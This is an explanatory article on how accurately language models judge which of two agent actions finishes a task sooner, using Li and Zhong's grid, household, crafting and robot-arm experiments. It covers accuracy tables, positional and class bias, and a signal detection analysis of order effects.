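# Language models as judges of which of two agent actions finishes a task faster: accuracy, positional bias and reliability

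## What is a language model asked when it compares two actions?

A language model can judge the behaviour of an agent, which is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts, for example to move a marker around a grid or steer a robot arm. The model reads a description of a situation, a goal and two possible actions, and answers which action is better. Researchers use these answers to train or grade the agent, whereas they once paid people to make the same comparisons.

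Li and Zhong (2025), in *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?*, tested several models on this kind of comparison. One of their prompts describes an agent in a simulated kitchen that has been told to put a chilled potato in the microwave. The agent has just opened the fridge and found an egg, a lettuce and a pan. Li and Zhong give the judge a history of what the agent has seen and done and a list of the actions open to it, then ask whether it is better to go to a certain countertop or to close the fridge. The judge writes out its reasoning and then answers "FIRST" or "SECOND". The word "faster" does not appear in the prompt, but Li and Zhong's correct answer is the action that finishes the task in fewer steps, so it matters whether "better" and "faster" mean the same thing in a given case.

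### States, values and the preference label

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. A state is the situation in which the agent must act. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. After each action the agent receives a number called a reward, and the designer of the task tries to choose the rewards so that a higher total means a better attempt. Many designers also use a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, and multiply each reward by γ once for every step of delay.

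The action value, Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards. The choice of policy matters, because a good first move is worth little to an agent that blunders on the second. Li and Zhong assume an optimal policy, one that earns the highest expected total from every state. Writing Q* for the action value under that policy, the correct answer for two actions a1 and a2 is a preference label:

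- +1 if Q*(s, a1) is greater than Q*(s, a2)
- −1 if Q*(s, a1) is less than Q*(s, a2)
- 0 if the two are equal

The label records which action is better but not by how much. An action that saves two steps and an action that averts a disaster both get +1. Mathematical models of human judges usually account for the size of the difference. For example, *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats each human choice as partly random, where the probability of picking an action depends on how far its value exceeds the other's.

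Someone with a simulator but no optimal policy can still estimate the label. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of the field, describes a method that simulates each action from the given state, follows the agent's current policy afterwards, and compares the rewards. The estimate depends on how good that policy is.

### When the better action is the faster one

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the attempt ends at the goal. The total reward is then minus the number of steps. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) uses this scheme to turn action values into distances. The optimal value of an action, Q*, is minus the length of the shortest path to the goal that begins with that action, so the action with the higher value has the shorter path.

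A second scheme gives the same ranking. The agent receives nothing until it reaches the goal, then a reward R, discounted by a factor γ for each of the T steps it took. The total is γ^T × R, which grows as T shrinks because γ is below 1. *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021) uses this fact to prove that in a task with a single rewarding goal, every optimal policy is a shortest-path policy.

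The arithmetic is easy to follow in *Cliff Walking*, a practice problem from Gymnasium, a public library of test environments. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, numbered from zero at the top left. The player starts in the bottom-left corner, (3, 0), and must reach the bottom-right corner, (3, 11). The ten cells between them are a cliff. The player loses 1 point for each step, but a step into the cliff loses 100 points and returns the player to the start.

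Li and Zhong work through an example at position (1, 5), one row below the top. The goal is two rows down and six columns to the right, so the shortest route takes 8 steps. The table gives the position after each possible move, the number of steps remaining, and the action value under both reward schemes, with γ = 0.9 and a goal reward of 1.

| Action | Next position | Steps left | Q*, cost of 1 per step | Q*, discounted goal reward |
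|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 6) | 7 | −8 | 0.43 |
| Down | (2, 5) | 7 | −8 | 0.43 |
| Up | (0, 5) | 9 | −10 | 0.35 |
| Left | (1, 4) | 9 | −10 | 0.35 |

Comparing right with up gives the label +1. Comparing up with right gives −1, although only the order has changed. Right and down tie because the agent must eventually make both kinds of move and can make them in either order. Li and Zhong exclude ties between equally good actions from their scoring.

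All four moves cost 1, so the judge can't separate them by immediate reward and has to work out what comes next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, make a similar point about longer stretches of behaviour. They draw two short paths that have each cost 2 so far, only one of which has made as much progress towards the goal as possible. They expect readers to prefer the efficient path, and human preferences from their earlier work fit that expectation better than they fit a model based only on the reward collected so far. Their measure is the advantage of an action, which is its Q* minus the Q* of the best action available. At (1, 5), moving right has an advantage of 0 and moving up has an advantage of −2, because the agent takes one step in the wrong direction and needs another to make up for it.

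### When value and speed part

Cliff Walking itself contains a small exception. At the start, moving right takes the player over the cliff and back to the start, while moving left runs into the edge of the grid and leaves the player in place. Either move wastes one step and leaves 13 to go, so the two are equal by step count. But Gymnasium's rewards for the whole route total −113 with the fall and −14 with the bump.

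The gap widens when chance is involved. Gymnasium offers a slippery version of the game in which the player sometimes slides sideways, so every step of the short route along the cliff edge risks a fall. A longer route higher up the grid can then have the better value. The same is true for an agent that is still learning and occasionally makes a random move.

Falls that the agent cannot undo cause a harder problem, because the two reward schemes can then favor different routes. Suppose a robot can take two routes to its goal. The risky route takes 5 steps nine times out of ten, but on the tenth the robot falls down a staircase and can never get back up. The safe route always takes 10 steps. With a discounted goal reward and γ at 0.9, the risky route is better, worth about 0.53 against 0.35. With an undiscounted penalty of 1 per step, the safe route is better, because a robot at the bottom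 of the stairs accumulates penalties forever and the risky route's expected penalty is therefore infinite. Koenig and Liu (2002) proved in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* that if some plan is certain to reach the goal, the undiscounted step penalty always selects such a plan. Discounting removes this guarantee under either scheme.

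Sometimes no plan is certain to reach the goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) points out that every policy then has an infinite undiscounted cost, so cost can no longer be used to rank them. One remedy is to assign failure a finite penalty. A traveller going to a concert in another city may sensibly risk a tight airline connection rather than hire a jet, since the worst outcome is losing the value of the ticket. For climbers on Everest, no finite penalty is adequate, so Kolobov and colleagues first maximise the chance of reaching the goal and only then minimise the cost. If a prompt asks which action is "better" without specifying how bad failure is, the judge has to guess.

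Li and Zhong saw something similar in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which sometimes rejected optimal moves in Cliff Walking because it treated distance from the cliff as important. In one wrong answer that they print, the agent stands at (0, 4) and the question is whether moving down is the best action. The model answers no and recommends going right first, to stay clear of the holes. Both moves leave 9 steps. Moves never slip in this game, so distance from the edge doesn't matter, and the model's mistake is about the rules. The same caution could be correct in the slippery version.

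### Why anyone asks a model

Designers need a judge mainly because they cannot write down the right reward for every task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to express a reward for either task as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt often produces an agent that scores well without doing what the designer wanted. People can still recognise good behaviour, even if they could not demonstrate it themselves.

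Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The researchers chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found comparisons easier in some domains. They used the answers to train a reward model, which predicts a score that the agent learns to increase. Others had already trained agents on human ratings and rankings for years, but mostly on much simpler tasks. The new method worked on Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and a person needed only about an hour to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

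Human time was still the main expense. Contractors made hundreds or thousands of comparisons for each task, at three to five seconds each. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) credit a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic with first using a language model's preferences in this role, mixed with human ones. Lee and colleagues trained one text-writing model on human labels and another on a language model's labels, and human raters liked their summaries and helpful dialogue equally well. Lee and colleagues estimated that the language model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

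That result concerns prose, which is judged by what human readers prefer. It gives little evidence of whether a model can count the steps to a goal. For agents, *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024) reports that language-model feedback on behaviour brought consistent gains on three benchmarks. It also warns that the method needs an accurate description of the scene in words, and that models sometimes invent facts about unfamiliar environments. By 2026 the practice had spread to models that take images as input. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes a system that uses such a model's preferences to train a simulated robot arm.

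Most of this work compares stretches of behaviour, but Li and Zhong compare single actions taken in the same state. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that comparisons within one state can be easier to collect, since the judge of a video game needs to see only one frame instead of a whole recording. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared short clips nearly as fast as single states, and that the clip comparisons were more useful. The tradeoff may be different for a language model, because a full trajectory in text can run to many pages.

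### The other questions a judge can answer

Li and Zhong call the choice between two actions preference feedback and describe it alongside four other kinds. In binary feedback, the judge sees one action and answers yes or no to whether it is the best available. When Li and Zhong asked whether an action was "good or bad", the models approved sensible actions that were not optimal. Asking "is this the best action you can take?" produced far fewer false approvals. In action advising, the judge names the best action, and in goal advising, it names the best next state. In delta action feedback, the judge sees a movement, such as that of a robot's gripper, and proposes a correction to it.

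At (1, 5) in Cliff Walking, a correct judge says no to "up", advises "right" or "down", and gives (1, 6) or (2, 5) as the next state. The preference question is easier because it only covers two actions. A judge can correctly prefer "right" to "up" without determining whether another action is better than "right", and if both options are poor, a correct answer doesn't identify a good one. A random guess between two actions is also right half the time, while a random guess among the dozens of actions in the kitchen task is nearly always wrong, so raw accuracy on the preference question is not directly comparable with raw accuracy on action advice.

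### Kinds of judge and kinds of bias

A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers. R1 and Alibaba's QwQ are examples. A model without that training, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, is a non-reasoning model even when the prompt tells it to think step by step, as Li and Zhong's prompts do.

Positional bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the prompt. Class bias is a tendency to give one answer, such as "no", more often than the facts warrant. To detect positional bias, a researcher can run a swap test, asking about the same pair twice with the order reversed the second time. If the preferred action changes, the result is a flip. A judge that answers "FIRST" both times has flipped, since "first" meant a different action each time. A judge that chooses the same action both times passes the test, even if that action is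 the slower one.

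## How often do language models pick the faster action?

The best judge in Li and Zhong's experiment, DeepSeek's R1, picked the faster action in every scored pair from Cliff Walking, but it did little better than chance when the agent was a robot arm. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was near or below chance in four of the six environments.

### From a state to a scored answer

Li and Zhong first collected a set of states. Cliff Walking is small enough that they used all 37 cells where the player can stand, excluding the cliff and the goal. In the other environments, they recorded the states reached by three policies: an expert policy, a random policy that gives every action an equal chance, and a half-expert policy that switches between the two at random. The expert reaches states on a good route to the goal, while the random policy rarely gets far from the start.

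Each legal action in a state was paired with every other, in both orders. In Cliff Walking, the four moves give 12 ordered pairs per cell, or 444 across the 37 cells. ALFWorld, the simulated household, offers about 27 actions in a typical state and nearly 2.8 million pairs in total, of which the judges saw a random sample of 1,000.

Li and Zhong determined the correct answers differently depending on the environment. They wrote out the optimal moves by hand for Cliff Walking and found them by exhaustive search for two other grid games. ALFWorld and the crafting game HierarchyCraft have built-in planners, but a planner returns only one good action even when several are equally good. For these two environments, Li and Zhong therefore searched for every action after which the agent could still finish in the planner's number of steps, and counted them all as optimal.

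Then they prompted the judge and compared its choice with the correct one. In ALFWorld, the question was "Given go to countertop 2 or close fridge 1, which action is better?"

Li and Zhong scored only the pairs with one optimal and one non-optimal action, which excludes ties between optimal actions but also every choice between two non-optimal ones. This leaves 266 of the 444 pairs in Cliff Walking. The share is much smaller in ALFWorld, where only about 7% of the pairs include an optimal action if one action in 27 is optimal. A judge could get a perfect score without being able to tell whether an action that wastes two steps is better than one that wastes ten. Those comparisons matter for training a beginner, since most of the actions an untrained agent tries are poor.

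### The six environments

Cliff Walking gives the judge a pair of coordinates. Two more environments come from MiniGrid, a library of grid puzzles, and give the judge a map made of text characters, with # for a wall and an arrowhead for the agent. In Door Key, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to the goal on a 5-by-5 map that includes the outer walls. In Four Rooms, the agent must find the gaps between the rooms on a 19-by-19 map with no key or door. In both games the agent moves only in the direction it faces, so a judge that misreads the arrowhead will misjudge the move.

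HierarchyCraft imitates the crafting rules of Minecraft. The agent must obtain a diamond by gathering wood and stone, making tools from them, and moving between zones such as a forest and a swamp. The game has 201 actions, of which about 11 are legal at a time. ALFWorld presents its household tasks in a similar text format. Both games hide part of the world, so an agent doesn't know, for example, what is in a cabinet until it looks.

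Missing information probably puts a ceiling on ALFWorld scores. The search for optimal actions counts steps in the simulator, where the location of the target object, such as a potato, is already set, but the judge has only what the agent has seen. If the choice is between two unopened cupboards and the potato is in one of them, even a perfect reasoner can only guess which to open.

The last environment, Robomimic, is a simulated robot arm that has to lift a cube. The judge reads the coordinates of the gripper and the cube, and each action is a row of numbers that sets how far to move along each axis and whether to open or close the gripper. The possible actions can't all be listed, so Li and Zhong had no computed optimum. Their expert was instead a policy that had learned to imitate demonstrations and always succeeded at the task. When they added random noise to its actions, its success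 rate began to drop once the noise exceeded 0.28, so they counted any action within 0.28 of the expert's as optimal. The Robomimic score therefore measures agreement with a successful expert, whose actions may not have been the fastest.

### Accuracy on written descriptions

The table gives the share of scored pairs in which each judge chose the optimal action. The states come from the expert policy, except in Cliff Walking, which uses all 37 cells.

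| Environment | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | QwQ 32B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Door Key | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Four Rooms | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Robomimic | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| HierarchyCraft | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

A judge that guesses at random will score about 0.5, and so will one that always answers "FIRST", provided the correct action comes first half the time. Scores can fall well below that because Li and Zhong also marked an answer wrong if it was badly formatted or named something that wasn't one of the options. Llama 8B scored 0.33 in Cliff Walking, which is what a judge would score if a third of its answers were unusable and the rest were random guesses. This explanation is likely because format errors came overwhelmingly from the small models.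 Llama 8B scored 0.51 in another run, with the rules of the game spelled out.

The ALFWorld sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of at least three points either way, so Llama 8B's 0.49 there is indistinguishable from guessing. The five-point difference between QwQ and R1 is probably real but not large.

On preferences, QwQ and the larger Llama 70B are level in Four Rooms, and Llama 70B leads by 12 points in Robomimic. This contradicts Li and Zhong's claim that QwQ consistently outperforms Llama 70B. Results from other states support the claim only in Four Rooms, where QwQ leads by 0.73 to 0.59 on the half-expert's states and by 0.64 to 0.59 on the random agent's. In Robomimic, Llama 70B leads on all three sets of states.

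Llama 70B's score of 0.51 for HierarchyCraft in the main table also looks odd. It scored 0.81 in that game on the half-expert's states, 0.76 on the random agent's, and 0.93 with worked examples in the prompt. These higher figures are probably closer to its real ability, and the 0.51 does not show that the model knows nothing about crafting a pickaxe.

Every judge did worse on Four Rooms than on Door Key, even though Four Rooms has simpler rules. The size of the map is probably the reason. In Four Rooms, a text model has to match positions in two separate lines of 19 characters to see that one cell is directly below another, and a route across the map needs many such matches. Door Key has only nine interior cells, and the walls and the door take up some of those.

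R1's Robomimic scores are the strangest in the experiment. They drop from 0.56 on the expert's states to 0.23 on the half-expert's and 0.12 on the random agent's, while random guessing would give 0.5. Either R1 produced many unusable answers, or something steered it towards the wrong action.

One of the robot prompts that Li and Zhong print, for a related question, contains a sign error that could help explain the Robomimic results. The prompt puts the gripper at a height of 0.829 and the object at 0.820, so the object's height relative to the gripper should be -0.009, but the prompt gives it as +0.009. The signs on the other two axes are also reversed. A judge that relied on these values would favour moving the gripper up and away from the cube. If the preference prompts had the same error, the models that followed them most closely would have lost the most accuracy, and the effect would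 have been larger on random states, where the gripper wanders further from the cube. This is a guess, but it's a good reason not to read the Robomimic row as a measure of how well language models understand robot arms.

### Pictures in place of text

Li and Zhong repeated the experiment in two of the environments with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The judges were OpenAI's o4-mini and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL, and each saw a screenshot instead of a written description of the state.

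| Environment | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Key | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Robomimic | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

In Door Key, the pictures did not help. Qwen 72B scored 0.60 from images, while Llama 70B, a text model of about the same size, scored 0.75 from the character map. A five-by-five puzzle is easy to describe in text, and the weaker vision models often misread which way the agent was facing or where the walls were. In Robomimic, even the lowest image score beat the best text score. Li and Zhong attribute this to the fact that a model must understand mechanics to interpret a list of coordinates, while an image directly shows that the gripper is to the left of the cube.

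That may be right, but the comparison changes the model family and the wording of the prompt as well as the picture. The image prompt that Li and Zhong print for the robot task explains which way the gripper moves when each number is positive or negative. The text prompt they print doesn't explain this, and it contains the reversed line. The ranking of the models is also odd. The 7B model, the worst of the four at Door Key, ties for first place in Robomimic and reaches 0.92 on the random agent's states, but it falls to 0.54 when the prompt includes a history of earlier steps. None of the four ever named an optimal robot action unaided, but they had some ability to pick the better of two movements, and it's hard to tell where that ability came from.

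Accuracy was lower on other robot tasks. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested whether small vision-language models could tell which of two images showed more progress. The correct answer was based on the simulator's distance from the object to its goal or, if that was equal, from the gripper to the object. For each of seven tasks, the models compared 100 images with one another in both orders, making 10,000 comparisons. Accuracy ranged from 0.48 for opening a drawer to 0.75 for opening a microwave, and chance was 0.495. Comparing two situations differs from comparing two commands in one situation, but both require the judge to see what the arm still has to do, so scores around 0.8 on one task are weak evidence that images solve the problem.

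Judges built for robots have a related weakness. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 of them on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best could rank whole attempts well enough to select the good ones, but their moment-by-moment scores followed the time elapsed more closely than the actual state of the task.

### Choosing between two actions and naming the best one

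Li and Zhong also asked the text models to name the best action. The scores on this task only partly support their conclusion that preferences and yes/no answers are generally the easiest kinds of feedback to get right, especially for models without reasoning training.

| Environment | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | QwQ 32B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
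| Door Key | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Four Rooms | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Robomimic | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ALFWorld | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| HierarchyCraft | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

The two Llama models did better on preferences in Door Key, Four Rooms and Robomimic, as Li and Zhong say. But guessing is also right half the time with two options, compared with about a third of the time with the three actions of Four Rooms. Llama 8B's score of 0.32 in Four Rooms is about what guessing would give, and its 0.59 on preferences is not much better than guessing.

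In ALFWorld, by contrast, Llama 70B named an optimal action in 83% of states, out of about 27 candidates, but chose the better of two actions only 67% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile. Suppose each state has exactly one optimal action, and the judge compares two actions by working out the best one in that state and checking whether it is in the pair. Every scored pair contains the optimal action, so the judge would be right in the 83% of states where it knows that action and in about half of the rest by chance, or roughly 91% of the time.

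Ties explain some of the shortfall, because a state can have several optimal actions and the one in the pair may not be the one the judge would have named. The rest suggests that the model did not work out the best action before comparing. A bias towards one position in the prompt may also have lowered its score. Llama 8B in Cliff Walking is a more extreme case. It got only 33% of the comparisons right, although it knew enough about the grid to name an optimal move in 68% of states.

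Other evidence suggests that a model's answer can be worse than the information it has. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three models that had to cross a five-by-five grid with obstacles while seeing only the neighbouring cells. The researchers scored each move by the shortest remaining route on the map the agent had discovered so far, treating unknown cells as free. The correct answer therefore depends only on what the agent has seen, which avoids the difficulty in ALFWorld. Qwen2.5 7B chose a best move in about 41% of states, GPT-OSS-20B in 62% and Qwen2.5 32B in 64%.

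Luo and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the value of each move from the model's internal activations. The probe identified a best move in about 98% or more of the same states. It also worked where the agent had to make a detour around an obstacle, so it was not just measuring the straight-line direction to the goal. Because the probe learned from correct answers on 1,200 maps, its accuracy shows only that the information was present in a form a simple formula could extract. Luo and colleagues did not ask the model to compare two moves, and it may not have been able to use the information to do so. Still, a wrong action is weak evidence that a model can't tell good actions from bad ones, and it may be worth asking the question in more than one form.

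### How the judges go wrong

Li and Zhong sort the wrong answers into four types, without giving counts. The simplest are format errors, in which the judge fails to write valid JSON, the structured text format the prompt asks for, or answers "BOTH" when it must choose one action. A program that collects labels can discard such answers or ask again, so these errors hurt the scores more than they hurt practical use.

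Missing knowledge is most common in HierarchyCraft, where one model applied reasonable logic to incorrect facts. The model correctly identified that it needed more wood but proposed searching the swamp, when the shorter plan was to walk to the forest and search there. It also treated planks and sticks as enough to build a furnace, which requires eight cobblestones in the game.

In faulty reasoning, by contrast, the judge knows the rules but misapplies them. In Robomimic, models stated the formula for the gripper's new position but got the arithmetic wrong. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which several Qwen2.5 models labelled pairs of trajectories in a small grid poorly, mainly because they miscounted the agent's visits to the goal. GPT-4.1 wrote a few lines of Python to count the visits and labelled all 100 pairs correctly. Giving the judge a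 calculation tool may reduce this type of error more than using a better model.

The fourth type is visual misunderstanding. Given one Door Key screenshot, a vision-language model judged the goal to be straight ahead, overlooked the wall in between, and chose to move forward.

Text models also misread maps, an error that doesn't clearly fit any of the four types. Li and Zhong print only one wrong preference in full, from a text version of Door Key. The agent has the key and faces right, towards an unlocked door, and can either move forward or turn left. The judge misreads the agent as facing down. The rest of its reasoning is consistent with that mistake, since moving forward would then hit a wall and turning would be better.

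*Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) reports a manual check of 30 suggestions that a model made in grid worlds drawn as text. The check separated misreading of the map from bad reasoning. The suggestions matched the optimal action 73% of the time, and when the model had read the map correctly, its reasoning was sound 84% of the time. Thirty cases are too few for firm conclusions, but the check takes little work, and a designer can use it to decide whether to fix the description of the state or the judge.

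### "Better" and "faster"

R1's tendency to keep away from the cliff is harder to classify. Li and Zhong treat it as a knowledge error, an assumption about the game that the rules don't support. But the Cliff Walking instructions they print give the agent a target position and tell it not to leave the grid or fall into the holes. They don't mention the number of steps, so a reader following them carefully might well think that staying well away from the cliff was part of a good answer.

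R1's written reasoning only partly supports this defence, because it considered speed as well as safety and was wrong about speed. It rejected the move down from (0, 4) partly on the ground that the move "doesn't shorten the path", but the move brings the goal one step closer. It also correctly listed the holes as columns 1 to 10 of the bottom row, which was enough to establish that (1, 4) was safe.

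That example is a yes/no question. In the preference test, right and down tie at (0, 4), and ties did not count. R1 could therefore show the same preference for the safer-looking of two equally fast moves every time and still score 1.00.

The kitchen question is ambiguous in the same way, though less so. Most people would say that closing the fridge before walking off is better, but it adds a step if the task doesn't require a closed fridge. Li and Zhong compared wordings for the yes/no question but report no such test for preferences. That test would involve asking the judge about each pair twice, once for which action is better and once for which finishes the task in fewer steps.

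In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) asked two Gemini models to compare continuations of LunarLander, a game in which the player steers a small spacecraft onto a pad. The correct answer was the continuation that earned the higher total reward. The models read physical descriptions of what happened but were not told how the game awards points. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose correctly on 65% of pairs and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash on 66%.

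Yu then examined where the judges disagreed with the reward. When exactly one of the two landers had crashed, the judges were almost always right. When one lander had come to rest and the other had run out of time, they agreed with the reward only 62% to 66% of the time. In three quarters of those timeouts, the lander was already motionless on the pad, on both legs, but it received no landing bonus because its engines were still firing slightly. The stated goal was to come to rest on the pad, and by that standard the judges' disagreement was reasonable. Yu attributes much of the apparent error to this mismatch between the goal and the reward. Some of the error came from harder comparisons, since the judges were close to chance whenever the two rewards were nearly equal.

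*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) handles the same problem in chess by leaving out doubtful cases. It scores written commentary on moves against a chess engine, which estimates how much each move reduces the player's chance of winning. The test excludes the 60 of 325 positions where the move lowered that chance by more than 10 and at most 20 percentage points. Human annotators often disagree with the engine about such moves, and often for sound practical reasons. Li and Zhong's labels don't exclude close cases, so a judge that picks a wrong turn in Four Rooms is marked fully wrong even if the turn adds two steps to a route of twenty.

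The word "better" in the prompt probably explains little of the failure in Li and Zhong's grid games. R1 was perfect or nearly perfect in Cliff Walking and Door Key with the same kind of prompt, so the word was clear enough for a strong model, and Llama 8B's unusable answers had nothing to do with its meaning. This is less certain for ALFWorld, because its tasks resemble real housework, which people have views about how to do properly. A designer who cares about speed can avoid the ambiguity by writing "in fewer steps" in the prompt, and should also say whether the agent ever slips.

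### Later tests of single decisions

The text models Li and Zhong tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Nobody seems to have tested the newer models on the same action pairs. Newer benchmarks use the same question format, but on tasks where no one can compute the optimum.

*ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests judges on agents that use software tools. Each item contains the history of an attempt, one correct next action and one incorrect one. WebPRMBench, which *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses, covers web browsing and compares one preferred action with four rejected ones. Its first score is how often the judge ranks the preferred action above a single rejected one, and random guessing scores 0.5. Its second score is how often the judge ranks the preferred action above all four, and random guessing scores 0.2. The second score is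 closer to what an agent needs when it has to pick one action from a list.

In these benchmarks, an action is "correct" if it matches a reference label. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) describes how one set of 3,000 labelled decisions was made. DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled each step of successful or high-scoring attempts three times, only steps with three matching labels were kept, and GPT-5.6-Sol reviewed those. Three matching labels from one model show that it is consistent, but the labels can still be wrong. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the labeller will then be scored as correct. This can't happen on small grids where the reference is a computed optimum, which is the main reason they are still useful.

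Exact answers are also available for two-player games small enough for a program to work out perfect play. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tests language models on such games. The models were unreliable even in simple games, and changing how the prompt represented the game made little difference. However, they were choosing moves rather than comparing two moves proposed by someone else, and Llama 70B's results in ALFWorld suggest that one ability is not a reliable guide to the other.

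## Do the models favour the first option, or the answer "no"?

Both biases appear, but not in every model. In Li and Zhong's one test of order, Llama 8B chose the first action about three times in four, while the larger Llama 70B showed almost no preference. When the researchers asked whether a single action was the best available, some models answered "no" far too often. On ALFWorld's household tasks, all four text models did this, and their accuracy was about the same as always answering "no".

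### The order test

Li and Zhong tested for positional bias in ALFWorld, using only the two Llama models. They showed the judge each pair of actions in both orders. A judge that ignores the order should be right equally often whether the optimal action comes first or second.

They conclude that Llama 8B strongly favours the action presented first and that Llama 70B is largely unaffected by position, but their printed accuracies contradict this. For Llama 8B, the printed accuracy is 0.76 with the optimal action first and 0.69 with it second, which would be a mild lean towards the first option. For Llama 70B, the figures are 0.23 and 0.64, which would be a strong lean towards the second.

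Two of the four numbers, 0.69 and 0.23, are almost certainly swapped. If each order makes up half the questions, the average of a model's two figures should match its overall accuracy on ALFWorld preferences, which is 0.49 for Llama 8B and 0.67 for Llama 70B. The printed figures average 0.725 and 0.435. Switching the two numbers brings the averages to 0.495 and 0.665 and makes the figures agree with the text. This is an inference, but it's hard to think of another explanation that fits so well.

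| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, optimal action first | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, optimal action second | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.495 | 0.665 |
| Share of answers choosing the first option | about 77% | about 53% |

The last row follows from the others. If a1 is the accuracy when the optimal action comes first and a2 is the accuracy when it comes second, the judge chooses the first option in a fraction a1 of the first set of questions and 1 − a2 of the second. Its overall rate of choosing the first option is therefore (a1 + 1 − a2)/2, which for Llama 8B is (0.76 + 0.77)/2.

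These rates are approximate because Li and Zhong count unusable answers as wrong, and the formula counts every wrong answer as a choice of the first option when the optimal action is second. If 10% of Llama 8B's answers were unusable, it chose the first option in about 72% of all its answers, or 79% of the usable ones, which is a large preference either way. Llama 70B's five-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance if the test had about 500 questions in each order.

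The averages also limit how often each model can have changed its preferred action when the order was swapped. Assuming usable answers, Llama 8B must have done so on at least 53% of the pairs, since it was right 76% of the time in one order and 23% in the other. For Llama 70B the minimum is only 5%, but the maximum is 67%. A model can answer "FIRST" both times on some pairs and "SECOND" both times on others, and these changes then cancel out in the average. An even split between first and second therefore doesn't show that the order had no effect on individual answers. Li and Zhong don't report how often the models changed their preferred action.

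They also did not run the test on QwQ or R1, although their introduction and conclusion both state that reasoning models have less positional bias. Their data support only the claim that the larger of two non-reasoning models had the smaller lean in one environment.

### Sensitivity and bias

A judge that favours the first option may still be able to tell good actions from bad, and a lack of bias doesn't rule out guessing. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of human perception, measures bias and the ability to discriminate separately. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use it to study how language models decide whether an action is warranted.

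The theory assumes that an observer receives some amount of evidence and gives a certain answer when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the evidence in cases where that answer is right and the evidence in cases where it is wrong. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold. In the order test, take "FIRST" as the answer of interest. The hit rate H is how often the judge says "FIRST" when the first action is better, and the false-alarm rate F is how often it says "FIRST" when the second action is better. Then:

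- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the judge gives the answer as often when that answer is wrong as when it is right. A negative c means the judge gives the answer too readily.

With a hit rate of 0.76 and a false-alarm rate of 0.77, Llama 8B leaned strongly towards answering "FIRST" (c = −0.72) and had no measurable ability to tell the two actions apart (d′ = −0.03). Removing the lean would only leave it guessing at random. Llama 70B had some ability to tell the actions apart (d′ = 0.85) and almost no lean (c = −0.07).

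Unusable answers could make the small model look slightly less able than it is. If a tenth of its answers were unusable, 55% of the rest were right, which is still too low to be much use.

A strong lean can lower average accuracy only slightly. Suppose a judge had Llama 70B's sensitivity and Llama 8B's lean. The formulas imply that it would be right 87% of the time when the better action came first and 39% of the time when it came second. Its average would be 63%, only three or four points below Llama 70B's actual score. A researcher who looked only at the average over balanced orders would probably miss the lean.

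The lean matters much more when the orders are not balanced. A designer might always put the agent's own action first and an alternative second, because that is easier to program. With a judge like Llama 8B, the labels would then favour whatever the agent already does.

### Precision and recall

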